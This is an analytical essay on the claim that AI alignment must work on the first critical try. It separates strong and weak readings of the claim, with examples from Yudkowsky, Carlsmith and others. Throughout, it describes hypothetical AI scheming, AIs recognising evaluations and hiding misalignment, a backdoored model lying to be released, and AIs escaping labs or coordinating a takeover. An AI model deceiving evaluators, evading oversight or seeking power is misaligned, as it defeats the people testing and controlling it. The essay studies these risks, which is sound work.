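# Strong and weak readings of the claim that AI alignment must work on the first try

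## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want without side effects they would object to. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) define it in roughly those terms in *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI*. This broad definition covers even ordinary matters, such as whether a writing assistant follows its instructions. People who worry about AI catastrophes usually mean something narrower. A reviewer for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes alignment techniques as ways of steering a system's goals, drives and values well enough that it does not kill everyone. The system is typically a superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, including strategy and invention.

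In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) explains why the narrower sense matters more as systems grow stronger. People can rely on an AI's weakness for safety only until it could take over the world if it tried. After that, their safety depends on how it makes choices, which is what alignment tries to get right.

The first-try claim is that the first time anyone runs an AI capable of killing everybody, its alignment must already be good enough, because a failure would leave no one to correct the mistake. The best-known source is *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted online in June 2022. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky gave a general audience a milder version, telling listeners that they need not accept his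 exact predictions, only expect things to go less than well on the first really critical try. The worry is older, however. In 2002, Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* argued that trial and error cannot be used to handle dangers that might end humanity, and it listed a badly programmed superintelligence among those dangers.

### How engineering normally improves

The claim is alarming mainly because engineers rarely have to succeed on the first try. John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, describes iteration as the usual method in most technical fields. People try a design, see what goes wrong, and correct it until it works. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives two everyday examples (ASI is artificial superintelligence). An engineer whose first toaster has a flaw builds another, and a programmer whose code fails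 rewrites a line and runs it again. He notes that programmers would get far less done if they could compile only once. Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, disputes much else in Yudkowsky's case but agrees that this is how humanity solves technical problems. He adds that people often settle arguments about method the same slow way, by being confronted with their failures.

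Iteration works only if people notice each failure and are still able to try again afterwards. Wentworth is mostly concerned with whether they notice. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers keep running into the same faults. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. No laboratory trial would have revealed the harm, because it would have had to run for decades across whole populations.

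People in both examples could still try again, but iteration stalled because they did not see the problem. Wentworth concludes that humanity probably survives if iteration can handle alignment, so the cases where iteration breaks down deserve the most attention. The first-try claim concerns the other condition for iteration, the chance to try again, which is lost when a failure removes the people who would have learned from it.

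### Ten dollars and a billion

An everyday comparison in Yudkowsky's essay introduces most of the vocabulary. Lending someone ten dollars and waiting to see what happens cannot show whether they are fit to look after a billion.

Iteration means lending small sums, watching what happens, and tightening the terms or changing the borrower after each disappointment. Handing over the billion is a critical try, which is an attempt whose failure would be catastrophic and would rule out another attempt. If the borrower keeps the money, the lender has nothing left to lend. Between the small loans and the billion there is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which someone tested a thing and the conditions in which they use it. The borrower may be the same person as before, but the temptation is different and the borrower knows it. A sensible thief would repay ten dollars in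 order to be trusted with the billion.

The lender does learn a little from the small loan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 candidates in 100 would steal the billion, and that 2 of those 10 are careless enough to pocket ten dollars as well. The small loan exposes those 2, leaving 8 thieves among the 98 who pass, so the risk of picking a thief falls from 10 percent to about 8. Repeating the loan a hundred times adds nothing, because the remaining 8 will repay ten dollars every time. A test closer to the real situation might reduce the risk more. If the lender could leave a million dollars within reach while the candidates believed that nobody was checking, and that exposed 6 of the 8, the risk among those still in the running would be about 2 percent.

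A critical try is not frightening if failure is unlikely enough. Carlsmith gives the example of taking a sip from a newly bought bottle of water. If the water is poisoned, the drinker will not learn from the mistake, but people drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. A critical try can also closely resemble earlier tries. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes critical tries from first tries in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He writes that calling something a first try means earlier tries differed in important ways, and that this is a matter of degree. Sending a rocket to orbit when nothing has yet left the atmosphere is very much a first try. It is hardly a first try to launch a capsule identical to ten that have already carried astronauts to the space station and back, even though the crew's lives depend on it. Similarly, giving a billion dollars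 to someone who has managed nine hundred million for years without supervision is critical but only slightly a first try.

The borrower in the comparison is intelligent and may be waiting for the right moment, but distribution shift can occur without such an agent. In 1993 NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The investigators' best guess, as Yudkowsky recounts it, was that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, gathered in the feed lines during eleven months of weightless flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers can test a probe in a vacuum chamber on the ground, but they cannot keep it weightless there for eleven months. On his account, experience from earlier probes and an excellent knowledge of physics brought the mission close to success, but it then failed under conditions that no test had reproduced.

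Yudkowsky expects both kinds of shift to happen together with AI. Any theory of how to survive an AI strong enough to kill everyone has to come from experiments that kill nobody when they go wrong, which means experiments on weaker AI. The real situation would differ from those experiments because failure would no longer be safe, and because the AI, unlike the borrower, would also have become more capable.

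### One phrase, two claims

People who say that alignment has to work on the first try may mean either of these:

- Nothing that anyone learns from weaker AI will help with the first system that could kill everybody.
- Whatever anyone learns from weaker AI, there will be no second attempt if the first system that could kill everybody turns out to be misaligned.

The first is the strong reading and the second is the weak reading. They are easy to confuse because the same words can express both. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." This is true of errors that end humanity, but a hurried reader could take it to include every error leading up to that point, which would make it false.

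In his 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano accepted the weak reading, that the first critical try has to succeed, and rejected the strong reading, that experiments beforehand teach nothing. *AGI Ruin* itself allows for gathering information from weaker systems, and Yudkowsky objects at length in his 2026 essay to readers who attribute the strong reading to him. Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore agree that a failed critical try does not permit another. They disagree about how much can be learned beforehand, which the weak reading does not settle.

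The two readings have different implications for what to do about AI. If the strong reading is right, a laboratory that spends a year looking for deception in its current models and training it away will be no safer when it runs a system capable of causing an irrecoverable catastrophe. Experiments would then be useless as preparation, and the only options would be to get everything right from theory or not to build that system. If only the weak reading is right, the same year of work might help a great deal or very little, depending on how closely the tests resemble the real situation and what people do with the results. The researcher Sam Marks makes this point in another comment on the 2026 essay, arguing that each level of capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe and that preparation with less capable AIs changes that chance substantially. How much it changes depends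 on the time available, how well people carry out the work, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones.

It is already hard to make tests similar enough to the real situation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (lead writers Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major challenge to safety testing. One example is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Such a model may understate its harmful abilities or conceal that it is misaligned, so the report calls for tests that work even when the model recognises them. The ten-dollar loan has the same weakness if the borrower knows it is a test. Evaluation awareness is a reason not to be complacent about current tests. It is also a problem for the strong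 reading, because researchers found it by experimenting on systems too weak to kill everyone, and they can now look for solutions before systems become more dangerous.

Christiano thinks the larger danger is that people will ignore good experiments. He argues that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failure will not force them to solve it in time. In his view, this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but the scientific problem only somewhat harder. Someone who held the strong reading could hardly make this distinction, because on that reading scientists have no experiments to learn from.

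### What to ask of an argument that uses the claim

A reader who meets the claim in an argument should first ask which reading the conclusion needs. For example, one person says that alignment must work on the first try, so safety tests on present models are a waste of money. Another starts from the same claim and concludes that no company should switch on a superintelligence until its tests come much closer to real conditions. The first conclusion needs the strong reading, while the second needs only the weak one and would make no sense on the strong one, because better tests wouldn't help either.

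On the weak reading, the argument usually also needs the transfer premise, which is that lessons from weaker systems will not carry over well enough to make the critical try safe. Carlsmith notes that this premise is separable from the point about having no retry, and he suspects that it is a core part of what worries people. The argument also assumes that a critical try will come at all. Carlsmith thinks it is not obvious that any single AI will ever be in a position to take over the world, and he wants people to work at preventing it, though he finds it harder to see how they would keep a whole group of AIs from reaching that position together. The argument further assumes that failure is reasonably likely, since a critical try that is very unlikely to fail gives little cause for worry. The Lawfare reviewer of the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, says that the two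 do not conclusively settle how difficult alignment is or whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

Even if the assumptions hold, the fact that a failure would be final does not make it probable, though it is a good reason for unusual care. Carlsmith cites the moon landing as a complex technical feat that people got right the first time, after enough practice in similar but less dangerous settings. Kokotajlo expects several critical tries and is gloomy about them, but he still puts the chance of success at perhaps two in three if the only problems were a single first critical try and people's usual overconfidence about their own projects. He puts the chance that the companies' current plans fail at 80 or 90 percent. He attributes the difference to further critical tries, poor understanding of how AI works, secrecy between companies and, above all, the pressure of the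 race between them.

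## The possible readings and how they differ

*Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* describes an exercise that is a small model of the weak reading. Participants must say how far from the bottom of a ramp to put a cup so that a ball rolling down the ramp lands in it. They may measure the ball and the ramp as much as they like and do partial runs, such as stopping the ball at the bottom or throwing it through the air, but they get only one full run. The rules also discourage trials that cover more than about half of the full run, because nobody knows exactly when an AI might race out of control, and experimenters want a margin.

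In an invented example, someone who places the cup by eye succeeds one time in twenty, while someone who has measured carefully succeeds nine times in ten. These are the untested chance and the tested chance. For AI, the untested chance is the chance of passing the critical try if nobody has experimented on weaker systems, and the tested chance is that chance if people have. The bar, meaning the chance of success people should insist on before going ahead, also matters. Nine in ten is plenty for a ball and a cup but presumably far too low for the survival of humanity.

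### Four claims in order of strength

Someone who says that alignment must work on the first try may be relying on any of four claims, each more pessimistic than the one before it.

| Claim | What it means for the chances | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction is irreversible | Nothing; both chances could have any value | No observation, since it is true by definition |
| The weak reading | Testing raises the chance, but people get only one draw | A lasting state of affairs in which no AI or group of AIs could take over if it tried |
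| The weak reading plus the transfer premise | Testing raises the chance, but not as far as the bar | Safety methods that keep working, with room to spare, as AIs grow stronger and tests come closer to real conditions |
| The strong reading | The tested chance equals the untested chance | A single lesson from a weaker system that improves the odds |

The weak reading goes beyond a definition by claiming that a critical try will come, since a critical try is by definition one that nobody can repeat after failing. A thought experiment in *AGI Ruin* shows what people would lose by having only one try. Yudkowsky imagines that every time an AI destroyed everything, people could go back four years and try again. He thinks that in a hundred years they would find out which ideas worked. A hundred years allows 25 attempts. If each had only a 10 percent chance of success, and people learned nothing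 from one to the next, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single attempt.

Everybody has to accept that extinction is irreversible, but accepting this doesn't commit anyone to the weak reading, and accepting the weak reading doesn't commit anyone to the transfer premise. Suppose testing raises the chance of success from 20 percent to 99.99 percent, and the required chance is 99.9 percent. The weak reading is true, because nobody gets another attempt in the remaining one case in ten thousand, but the transfer premise is false. If testing had raised the chance only to 40 percent, both would be true. There is no retry in either case, so we can't tell from the lack of a retry which case describes AI.

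The strong reading fits less neatly into this order. It shares with the weak reading the idea that people get one try, but it contradicts the idea that testing helps, so nobody can consistently hold both. Disaster isn't certain under the strong reading, because if AI systems turn out to be well behaved by default, the chance of success might be high enough even with useless tests. A participant in the discussion under *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* says the question that matters is whether people learn enough about alignment beforehand. The strong reading is about whether they learn anything at all.

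Something close to the strong reading is correct for some problems. Another participant gives the example of people who fear that a nuclear weapon of a certain yield might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a weapon with a tenth of the yield and then one with a fifth does not help them, because each safe explosion leaves them just as unsure about the full-sized one, so they have to calculate the risk instead. The same participant complains that people sometimes describe AI progress as gradual without explaining how the earlier steps make the later ones safer. It is fair to ask anyone who rejects the transfer premise for that explanation, but the complaint does not establish the strong reading for AI, since some faults that would matter in a very powerful system, such as deception, can show up in a weak one.

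The claims also differ in how easily evidence could overturn them. One useful lesson is enough to refute the strong reading. The transfer premise is harder to test because nobody can rehearse the last step, from the strongest safe system to the first dangerous one. Evidence has to come from earlier steps and from arguments that the last one resembles them. A commenter worries that defenders of the weak reading could make it impossible to refute. If an AI tried to take over and failed, they could reply that it was not a real superintelligence, and they might apply that term only to an AI that had already succeeded. To avoid this, they need to say in advance what would make a system dangerous enough to count.

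### Why a critical try need not be frightening

Most of the conceptual points in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* concern cases where the weak reading, or something like it, is true but nobody has reason to worry. Carlsmith first defines "critical" relative to an assumption. Acting on an assumption is a critical try with respect to it if being wrong would lead to a critical failure. Sipping bottled water is therefore critical with respect to the assumption that the water isn't poisoned, but not with respect to the assumption that it tastes nice.

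He then observes that anyone who wants to never have a certain failure has to avoid it the first time and every time after that. If someone resolves never to get an upset stomach from bottled water, the first bottle has to be harmless. This follows from the word "never", however easy or hard the resolution is to keep. Similarly, "we must get it right on the first try" may only be another way of saying how bad a failure would be.

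In his next example, a scientist plans a new, small experiment near a supervolcano. If the experiment set off an eruption that killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, so it is a critical try with respect to that danger. But if existing evidence makes such an eruption extremely unlikely, the untested chance of success is close to 100%, and the scientist can go ahead without first practising on smaller volcanoes.

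Carlsmith returns to the volcano in a footnote, this time with ambiguous evidence and a scientist who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of disaster. Even then, avoiding disaster may not require skill. Every way of doing the experiment may in fact be safe, with the 10 percent reflecting only the scientist's ignorance of the facts about the volcano. Carlsmith thinks some decisions about AI could be like this. A company may not know whether a system that seems aligned is scheming, which means pretending to be aligned in order to gain power later. If ordinary training does not produce schemers, the company will survive without having learned how to prevent scheming. He adds that going ahead under such doubt would still be extremely scary.

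This case shows that testing can help in two ways. It can help people improve the system, as practice runs improve a rocket. Even when it doesn't, it can help them decide whether to go ahead. A laboratory that could reliably detect scheming but not remove it would still be much safer than one that could do neither, provided it was willing to stop.

The moon landing differs from the volcano because practice raised the landing's chance of success from tiny to good. NASA also had experience and testing behind the Mars Observer probe, but the probe was lost. Neither mission had a second chance once it was under way, so they differed in how closely the preparation matched the flight. Neither example settles the question for AI. NASA could have built another moon rocket after a failed landing, even one that killed the crew, and neither spacecraft could try to pass its tests, as an AI might. Carlsmith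 says that if AIs worked against people's attempts to understand their motives, this would be a particularly important reason to doubt that safer experiments can teach enough.

### "First" and "critical" as separate properties

Kokotajlo's comment on the 2026 essay further separates "first" from "critical". A new toaster design is a first try but isn't critical, while another flight in the well-proven space capsule is critical but isn't a first try. The worrying cases score highly on both.

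On his account, a try is "critical" if failure would already be unacceptable, so whether it is critical depends on who is judging. An invention that explodes and kills its inventor is unacceptable to that inventor, but other inventors can learn from the accident. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Mars Observer, which was a single chance for a manager who had staked part of a career on it, but not for humanity. In arguments about AI, the relevant party is usually humanity as a whole. An AI project that ruins only the company behind it is critical for the shareholders but not for humanity, which can still try again.

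"First" comes in degrees, and counting earlier attempts is a poor way to measure it. In Kokotajlo's capsule example, the astronauts are new each time, but nobody expects that difference to decide whether the capsule flies. Another commenter suggests that the less a try resembles all the previous tries put together, the more of a first try it is. The same commenter imagines a series of asteroids. People see one ten years ahead and stop it with nuclear weapons. They see the next only six months ahead and must stop it much faster. A third is so large that all the world's nuclear weapons could not stop it. Each asteroid brings a new difficulty, so surviving the first two does not make the third routine.

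Kokotajlo lists several differences that could make a critical AI system unlike anything its developers had tested. The simplest is a change in design. He says AI companies do basic tests on possible improvements, combine them, test the combination at small scale, and then build the large version and start using it internally. In rocketry, fairly small design changes have led to major failures.

A more troubling difference arises if the AI has evaluation awareness, meaning it can tell whether it is being tested or really running a company's research. Engineers can test a space capsule with a dummy because the capsule responds to the dummy's weight much as it would to an astronaut's. Kokotajlo asks the reader to imagine capsule software with a setting that is always 1 during tests and 0 only when people are on board. Much of the program depends on this setting, and nobody can read the code.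 A hundred successful tests would then give rather little evidence about the first flight with a crew.

An AI that never intended to deceive anyone might also change after testing. During testing it may follow its instructions because of some combination of beliefs and desires. Later it works among a huge number of copies of itself, which make discoveries every hour and argue rapidly about strategy and philosophy. Some of those arguments might persuade it to want something else. Kokotajlo compares this to running a car for a day in the workshop and then for ten years in Texas dust and Canadian snow.

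All three are reasons to believe the transfer premise, but none concerns whether people could try again, so it helps to keep "first" and "critical" apart. The distinction also gives people two things to work on. They can make the critical try less of a first try, and so more likely to succeed, by running large, realistic tests of very similar situations and using techniques that prevent evaluation awareness. They can also make it less critical by adding redundancy, monitoring and incentives for the AI to cooperate, so that a failure would no longer be catastrophic and people could try again.

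Commenters disagree about how much the second approach would achieve. One has high hopes for interpretability, research into what goes on inside AI models, because noticing a problem early enough turns a critical failure into an ordinary one. Another replies that the company would then carry on for fear that a competitor might catch up, and everyone would die later. The disagreement depends on whether there is one critical try or a series. Kokotajlo expects a series, because he thinks each generation of AIs will help to build the next, and an aligned generation could still produce a misaligned successor. He expects the series to end eventually, when some generation finds a method of alignment that also works for those that follow.

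Another commenter proposes adding a further property, whether people can abort a try after it has begun. Someone replies that a try people can abort when it starts to go wrong was not critical. The proposal still affects whether the critical try is a first try. If people could run something very similar to the dangerous system, watch it misbehave and shut it down, they would have relevant experience before running the dangerous system itself. But a system people can still shut down may, for that reason, be too unlike one they can't shut down for the experience to carry over.

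### Does the label add anything to "extinction risk"?

A commenter on the 2026 essay reasonably asks why AI is called a "one-shot" problem if every extinction is irreversible, and gives three examples. In the first, a giant asteroid will hit the Earth very soon. In the second, global warming continues until agriculture becomes impossible. In the third, genetic engineers create people far more intelligent than anyone else who, by accident, are also psychopaths capable of organising a genocide.

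If "one-shot" only means that nobody can reverse the outcome, it applies to all three and adds no information. If it means that people have to succeed on their first try, the commenter asks what counts as a try. If deflecting a small asteroid counts as a first try at deflecting a large one, the large asteroid is no longer a one-shot problem, which seems wrong. One could equally argue that humanity made its first try at surviving AI in 2019, with the early language model GPT-2.

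The most useful reply in the same discussion reserves the term "critical try" for an act that would itself probably rule out another attempt. Switching on a superintelligence would qualify, because the system could probably stop people from switching on another, for instance by killing them. An approaching asteroid is more like a deadline than a critical try, because engineers might have time for two missions to deflect it, or one, or none, depending on how quickly they work. A shield close to the Earth would be a critical try against the same asteroid, because nobody could see how well it worked until the asteroid arrived, and by then it would be too late to build a better one.

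The same reply also treats global warming as mostly a deadline, since people can try one remedy after another. A different commenter adds that some kinds of geoengineering might be exceptions, if nobody could reverse their effects. A mistake in genetically engineering one person is probably recoverable, but a mistake across a whole generation might not be. If the engineers accidentally made everyone unusually docile or aggressive, those people would go on to vote, lead institutions and direct the next round of genetic engineering, and they might well prefer descendants who resembled them.

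NASA once made an irreversible mistake of this kind while using a system meant for correcting mistakes. Its engineers had built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio so that they could fix some problems after it reached Mars. As Yudkowsky recounts, in November 1982 they sent an update to protect the lander's ageing battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. NASA never regained contact. If the update had broken some less important function, the engineers could have sent another to fix it.

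This reply makes the label defensible but narrows it. "Critical" now describes an action rather than a danger in general, so calling the launch of a particular system a critical try is more precise than calling AI risk "one-shot". The narrower meaning also explains why several teams working separately to deflect an asteroid give humanity several chances, while several companies racing to build a safe superintelligence may not. As one commenter notes, the fastest company determines the outcome. GPT-2 also doesn't have to count as humanity's first attempt in any sense that matters, because its failure would not have prevented another attempt and it was very unlike a superintelligence.

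Defenders of the label disagree about which problems it covers. Another reply agrees that the asteroid is a one-shot problem. When someone suggested that AI differs from asteroids because earlier evidence about AI is worth so little, Yudkowsky said this was not what he meant. He answered that a country's defence in war differs from everyday policing because the country falls if the defence fails. So his "oneshotness" refers to the lack of a retry. How much people can learn in advance is a separate question, on which he also has firm views.

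### When even the weak reading would be false

There might never be a critical try of the sort most writers on alignment have in mind. It would require one or more AI systems to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Carlsmith describes as a position from which they would succeed in disempowering humanity if they tried. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage because some are much easier to prevent than others.

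An AI has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without the cooperation of any other AI agent. Carlsmith counts copies of a system as one agent if they share an origin and pursue the same goals for the world. He hopes people can prevent any AI from having this advantage by spreading power widely and continually improving defensive technology, so that the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI. This would be hard if a single AI started far ahead of the others or could quickly gain power by copying and improving itself.

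The most obvious way to restrain one superintelligent agent is to use others. A company might need a superintelligent security system to keep out a superintelligent hacker, and another to supervise an assistant whose work no human can follow. But the AIs that guard against one another may then hold a coordination advantage, meaning that they are able to work together and could take over if they did. Carlsmith considers this harder to avoid. People could rely more on AI tools that are not agents, or on technology whose properties humans can check for themselves, and they could deny the AIs any private means of communication. He thinks such measures might work for AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but he expects that some group of AIs will eventually gain a coordination advantage if development continues unabated.

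AIs might not need to cooperate to disempower humanity. One could escape from a laboratory and spread through data centres in one country, and another could do the same elsewhere without knowing about the first, or even as its rival. If enough of them did this and people could not contain them, humanity would end up powerless. Carlsmith calls this a correlation advantage and distinguishes versions of it by how close together in time the attempts would have to come.

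He thinks the short-term version is the hardest to rule out, because cutting off communication does not prevent it. Many AIs are unlikely to independently seize power at exactly the same moment, but it is more plausible that they would do so over days or weeks. A war or natural disaster could give all of them an opportunity at once, and one AI's visible attempt could lead others to join in. The long-term version is easier to prevent, because if the second escape comes six months after the first, people have had time to deal with the first and regain control.

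On Carlsmith's view, the weak reading is most open to doubt in its usual form, where a single AI could kill everyone. It is harder to avoid when the danger comes from many AIs, but disaster would then require a whole set of AIs to seek power, not just one. That is reassuring only if their failings are fairly independent, and AIs that learned from similar data by similar methods might share them.

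There may also be no clear moment when an AI gains such an advantage. Carlsmith notes that an attempted takeover succeeds with some probability, and that successive systems might each have a slightly better chance than the last. People might not know that the critical try was under way. Not every alignment failure would be critical, however. A commenter on the 2026 essay argues that a scheming AI that wants power would leave no second chance, but that an AI that only games its reward or behaves erratically in new situations would not wipe out humanity.

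Preventing AIs from gaining a decisive advantage would not entirely remove the need to get something right on the first try. Carlsmith acknowledges that people make a critical try, as he defines it, when they decide that a collection of AIs is safe on the assumption that it could not take over even if it tried. Yudkowsky says the same of plans in which several superintelligences keep one another in check, since everyone would be dead if the plan failed. People would then have to get containment right the first time, rather than alignment. Containment could be a much easier problem, or one that people may be able to test more realistically.

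Humanity could also lose control before any AI could seize it. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposes defining a critical try more broadly, as starting a new process that people are unlikely to stop even if it goes badly, because they can't or won't. The example is a large number of powerful AI assistants, each under control, that together speed up research more than tenfold. The commenter has not heard of a principled plan for controlling the result as a whole. In such a case, people could probably learn enough from smaller experiments beforehand, but the commenter doubts they would without a huge effort.

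## How to tell which reading a text relies on

People who use the first-try claim seldom say which reading they mean, so a reader usually has to work it out from the rest of what they write. Four steps help:

1. Find what the author says about information from weaker systems. If the author says nothing, that is not yet a denial.
2. If the author does deny something, check whether it is that people can learn *anything* from weaker systems or that they can learn *enough*.
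3. Look for a separate argument that people won't learn enough. The lack of a second attempt is not such an argument, because it would be just as real if the preparation were excellent.
4. Compare the conclusion with what the author has argued, and see whether it needs more.

The difference between "anything" and "enough" is easy to miss in a warning. One way to reveal it is to add a sentence such as "Weaker systems can teach us a good deal" and check whether the passage still makes sense. Suppose someone argues that alignment must work on the first try, so safety tests on present models are a waste of money. The added sentence is consistent with the premise but not with the conclusion, where the person has shifted from the weak reading to the strong one.

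Words of quantity, such as "many", are also worth checking. An author who says that many faults will stay hidden until an AI is dangerous allows that others may show up earlier, when people can still study them.

### What Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky opens *AGI Ruin* by limiting his claim. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out some vital task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he isn't asking for perfect alignment or mathematical proof. He also thinks the problem is solvable in principle. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that really work, he thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

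He compares those missing methods to the ReLU, a rule by which an artificial neuron passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. For decades most researchers used a more complicated and fragile rule, the sigmoid, because nobody had discovered the simpler one and shown that it worked. He expects humanity to make its first critical try with methods that are similarly complicated and fragile.

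In the preamble, Yudkowsky contrasts having a hundred years and unlimited retries with having little time and a first critical try. He doesn't mention there the situation that he and his critics both expect, in which the critical try comes after many harmless attempts at something weaker, so the preamble alone can't show which reading he holds. If anything, the ReLU counts slightly against the transfer premise, because researchers adopted it in networks that were tiny by today's standards and it kept working in much larger ones. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that a ReLU, unlike a powerful AI, can't behave differently when it is being watched.

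He deals with the missing case in point 3, which is the main source of the phrase "first critical try". The systems he has in mind are an AI that could build microscopic machines and has permission to do so, one that could get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to mix the ingredients for such machines, and one that could hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He says people can "gather all sorts of information beforehand" from less powerful systems, but can no longer learn from sufficiently catastrophic errors once they run more powerful ones. The word "sufficiently" allows for learning from smaller errors after that point.

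This is hard to reconcile with the strong reading but doesn't quite rule it out, because plentiful information can still be useless for the purpose. A lender could learn a lot about a borrower's taste in music without learning whether to trust them with a billion dollars. One has to read further to see whether Yudkowsky thinks the information would help.

Points 10 to 14 contain a separate argument, the transfer premise. He claims that alignment achieved under safe conditions would have to hold up under very different and dangerous ones, and that some problems will not appear until then. Someone could accept point 3 and reject all five of these points. His wording mostly fits the "not enough" reading. He says that problems "may" fail to show up at lower levels of intelligence, and that "many", not all, will not appear naturally in safe systems. He roughly guesses that about half will first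 appear after AIs start to deceive their developers, which leaves the other half to appear before. He also grants that researchers could deliberately provoke later problems early to study them. He says this would help to the extent that they foresaw the right problems and found solutions that carried over, which "sounds possibly kinda hard".

So *AGI Ruin* relies on the weak reading together with the transfer premise. It needs a very strong form of that premise, because Yudkowsky concludes that people are not on course for even a significant chance that anyone survives. For that to follow, the lessons from weaker systems would have to fall far short, which words like "may" and "many" can't establish by themselves. The reasons for his confidence are in his other arguments, such as the time limit in point 4. He thinks that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others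 will be able to as well. He adds that a first critical try would still be a grave threat by historical standards even with no time limit. People could then study weaker systems for as long as they liked, so he evidently expects such study to leave a dangerous gap however long it lasts.

Someone who stopped reading after point 3 could easily think Yudkowsky blames the lack of a retry for nearly all of the danger. He says there that practically all of the real lethality comes from having to get things right on the first sufficiently critical try. This is correct in the sense that unlimited retries would remove the danger, but lessons that carried over perfectly would remove it too. The danger needs both conditions, as a house fire needs both fuel and air, so it is odd to attribute practically all of it to one of them. In point 10 he also attributes "a huge amount of lethality" to the distribution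 shift, so he doesn't believe that the lack of a retry explains nearly everything.

### Two statements for wider audiences

In the *Full Transcript* of his 2023 interview with Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, Yudkowsky says that people could work out how to align AI if they had fifty years and unlimited free retries. He imagines that an optimistic team destroys the world, and everyone concludes that alignment is not so easy. Another team tries something cleverer and destroys the world again. Eventually people work out what keeps going wrong, for example that an AI trained towards one goal can end up with a different internal goal.

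Yudkowsky's complaint that other researchers wait to learn from failure what they could have worked out in advance makes sense only if people can learn something without a catastrophe. A listener might conclude otherwise from this story, because each lesson in it comes only after a world is lost. But Yudkowsky had taught the hosts the same lesson earlier in the interview by pointing out that humans use condoms even though natural selection shaped them only to pass on their genes.

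Elsewhere in the interview he says that weaker systems are safe to work with. He puts the danger from ChatGPT itself at zero and says people can run it any number of times without destroying the world. Much later he suggests that people who are good at breaking codes might try breaking AI systems, "because that's where you learn anything", and might discover something that makes alignment easier than he expects. The qualification is therefore missing from the passage about retries, where a listener most needs it, although he makes it elsewhere in the interview.

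On Bankless, he also gave reasons for thinking people won't learn enough. One is distribution shift. He says developers can get an AI to behave as they wish under conditions like those of its training, but he expects strange behaviour outside them. He also doubts that institutions learn much even from disasters, and complains that American health authorities seem to have learned very little from Covid. He predicts that if an AI accident killed a hundred thousand people, it would not look like the fault of artificial general intelligence, and the regulations that followed would miss the real danger. This argument about institutions is closer to Christiano's worry than to the strong reading, because it assumes that disasters offer lessons which institutions fail to learn.

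He sees no hopeful outcome unless he has made a mistake that happens to make the problem easier. He compares the situation to people writing an operating system while doubting that computer security is difficult, and puts their chance of producing a secure one at effectively zero. If the comparison is apt, it supports the transfer premise for developers who don't take the problem seriously, but it gives much less reason to expect failure from developers who do.

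Two years later, MIRI published *The Problem*, an introduction for general readers written mainly by Rob Bensinger and reviewed by Yudkowsky and Soares. *The Problem* begins its case in the language of "not enough", saying that many alignment problems do not appear naturally in systems too weak to be dangerous. In the next sentence, it concludes that people will have to get many of these right on the first critical try, without much time for iteration and with "no prior experience solving the problem on weaker systems".

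The meaning of this sentence depends on what "the problem" refers to. If it refers only to problems that have not yet appeared, the sentence is close to a truism, since nobody can have experience of solving a problem that has never come up. It may instead refer to alignment in general, which is how a newcomer is likely to read it, especially in a document with that title. Adding "Weaker systems can teach us a good deal" is consistent with the narrow reading but contradicts the broad one.

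A later analogy is harder to defend. MIRI imagines someone deciding whether to give a candidate a great deal of power, and claims that this person "won't learn anything" by giving the candidate power in a board game while the candidate knows they are being watched. This is stronger than Yudkowsky's comparison with the ten-dollar loan. The loan at least exposes a thief careless enough to steal ten dollars, and a board game might expose a candidate who can't resist cheating in front of witnesses, so "very little" would have been a fair description. The analogy also applies only to tests that the candidate recognises. Researchers might learn much more if they could watch an AI that believed nobody was watching.

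The rest of the document does not fit the strong reading. It says that people's ability to fail safely with superintelligence will be "extremely limited", which still leaves some ability. It also says that no amount of training on behaviour in toy settings will reliably eliminate power-seeking, but a method can help without being reliable. The document itself draws lessons from weaker systems. It cites January 2024 work by Anthropic on a model that received secret instructions during training, kept them secret during evaluations, and tried, incompetently, to calculate when lying would get it released. This work would not be evidence for the danger the document describes if nothing about weak models applied to strong ones.

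In the comments, a critic objected that the sentence about "no prior experience" would not hold if AI improved gradually. A defender replied by asking readers to imagine a city raising a dragon. However much experience people have with the dragon as a harmless baby, they will have to apply it correctly the first time the dragon is strong enough to burn the city. This is a good defence of the weak reading, and it shows why gradual change doesn't remove the critical try. But the city in the analogy has years of experience with a baby dragon, so the reply defends the claim that prior experience may be insufficient, not the original claim that people will have none.

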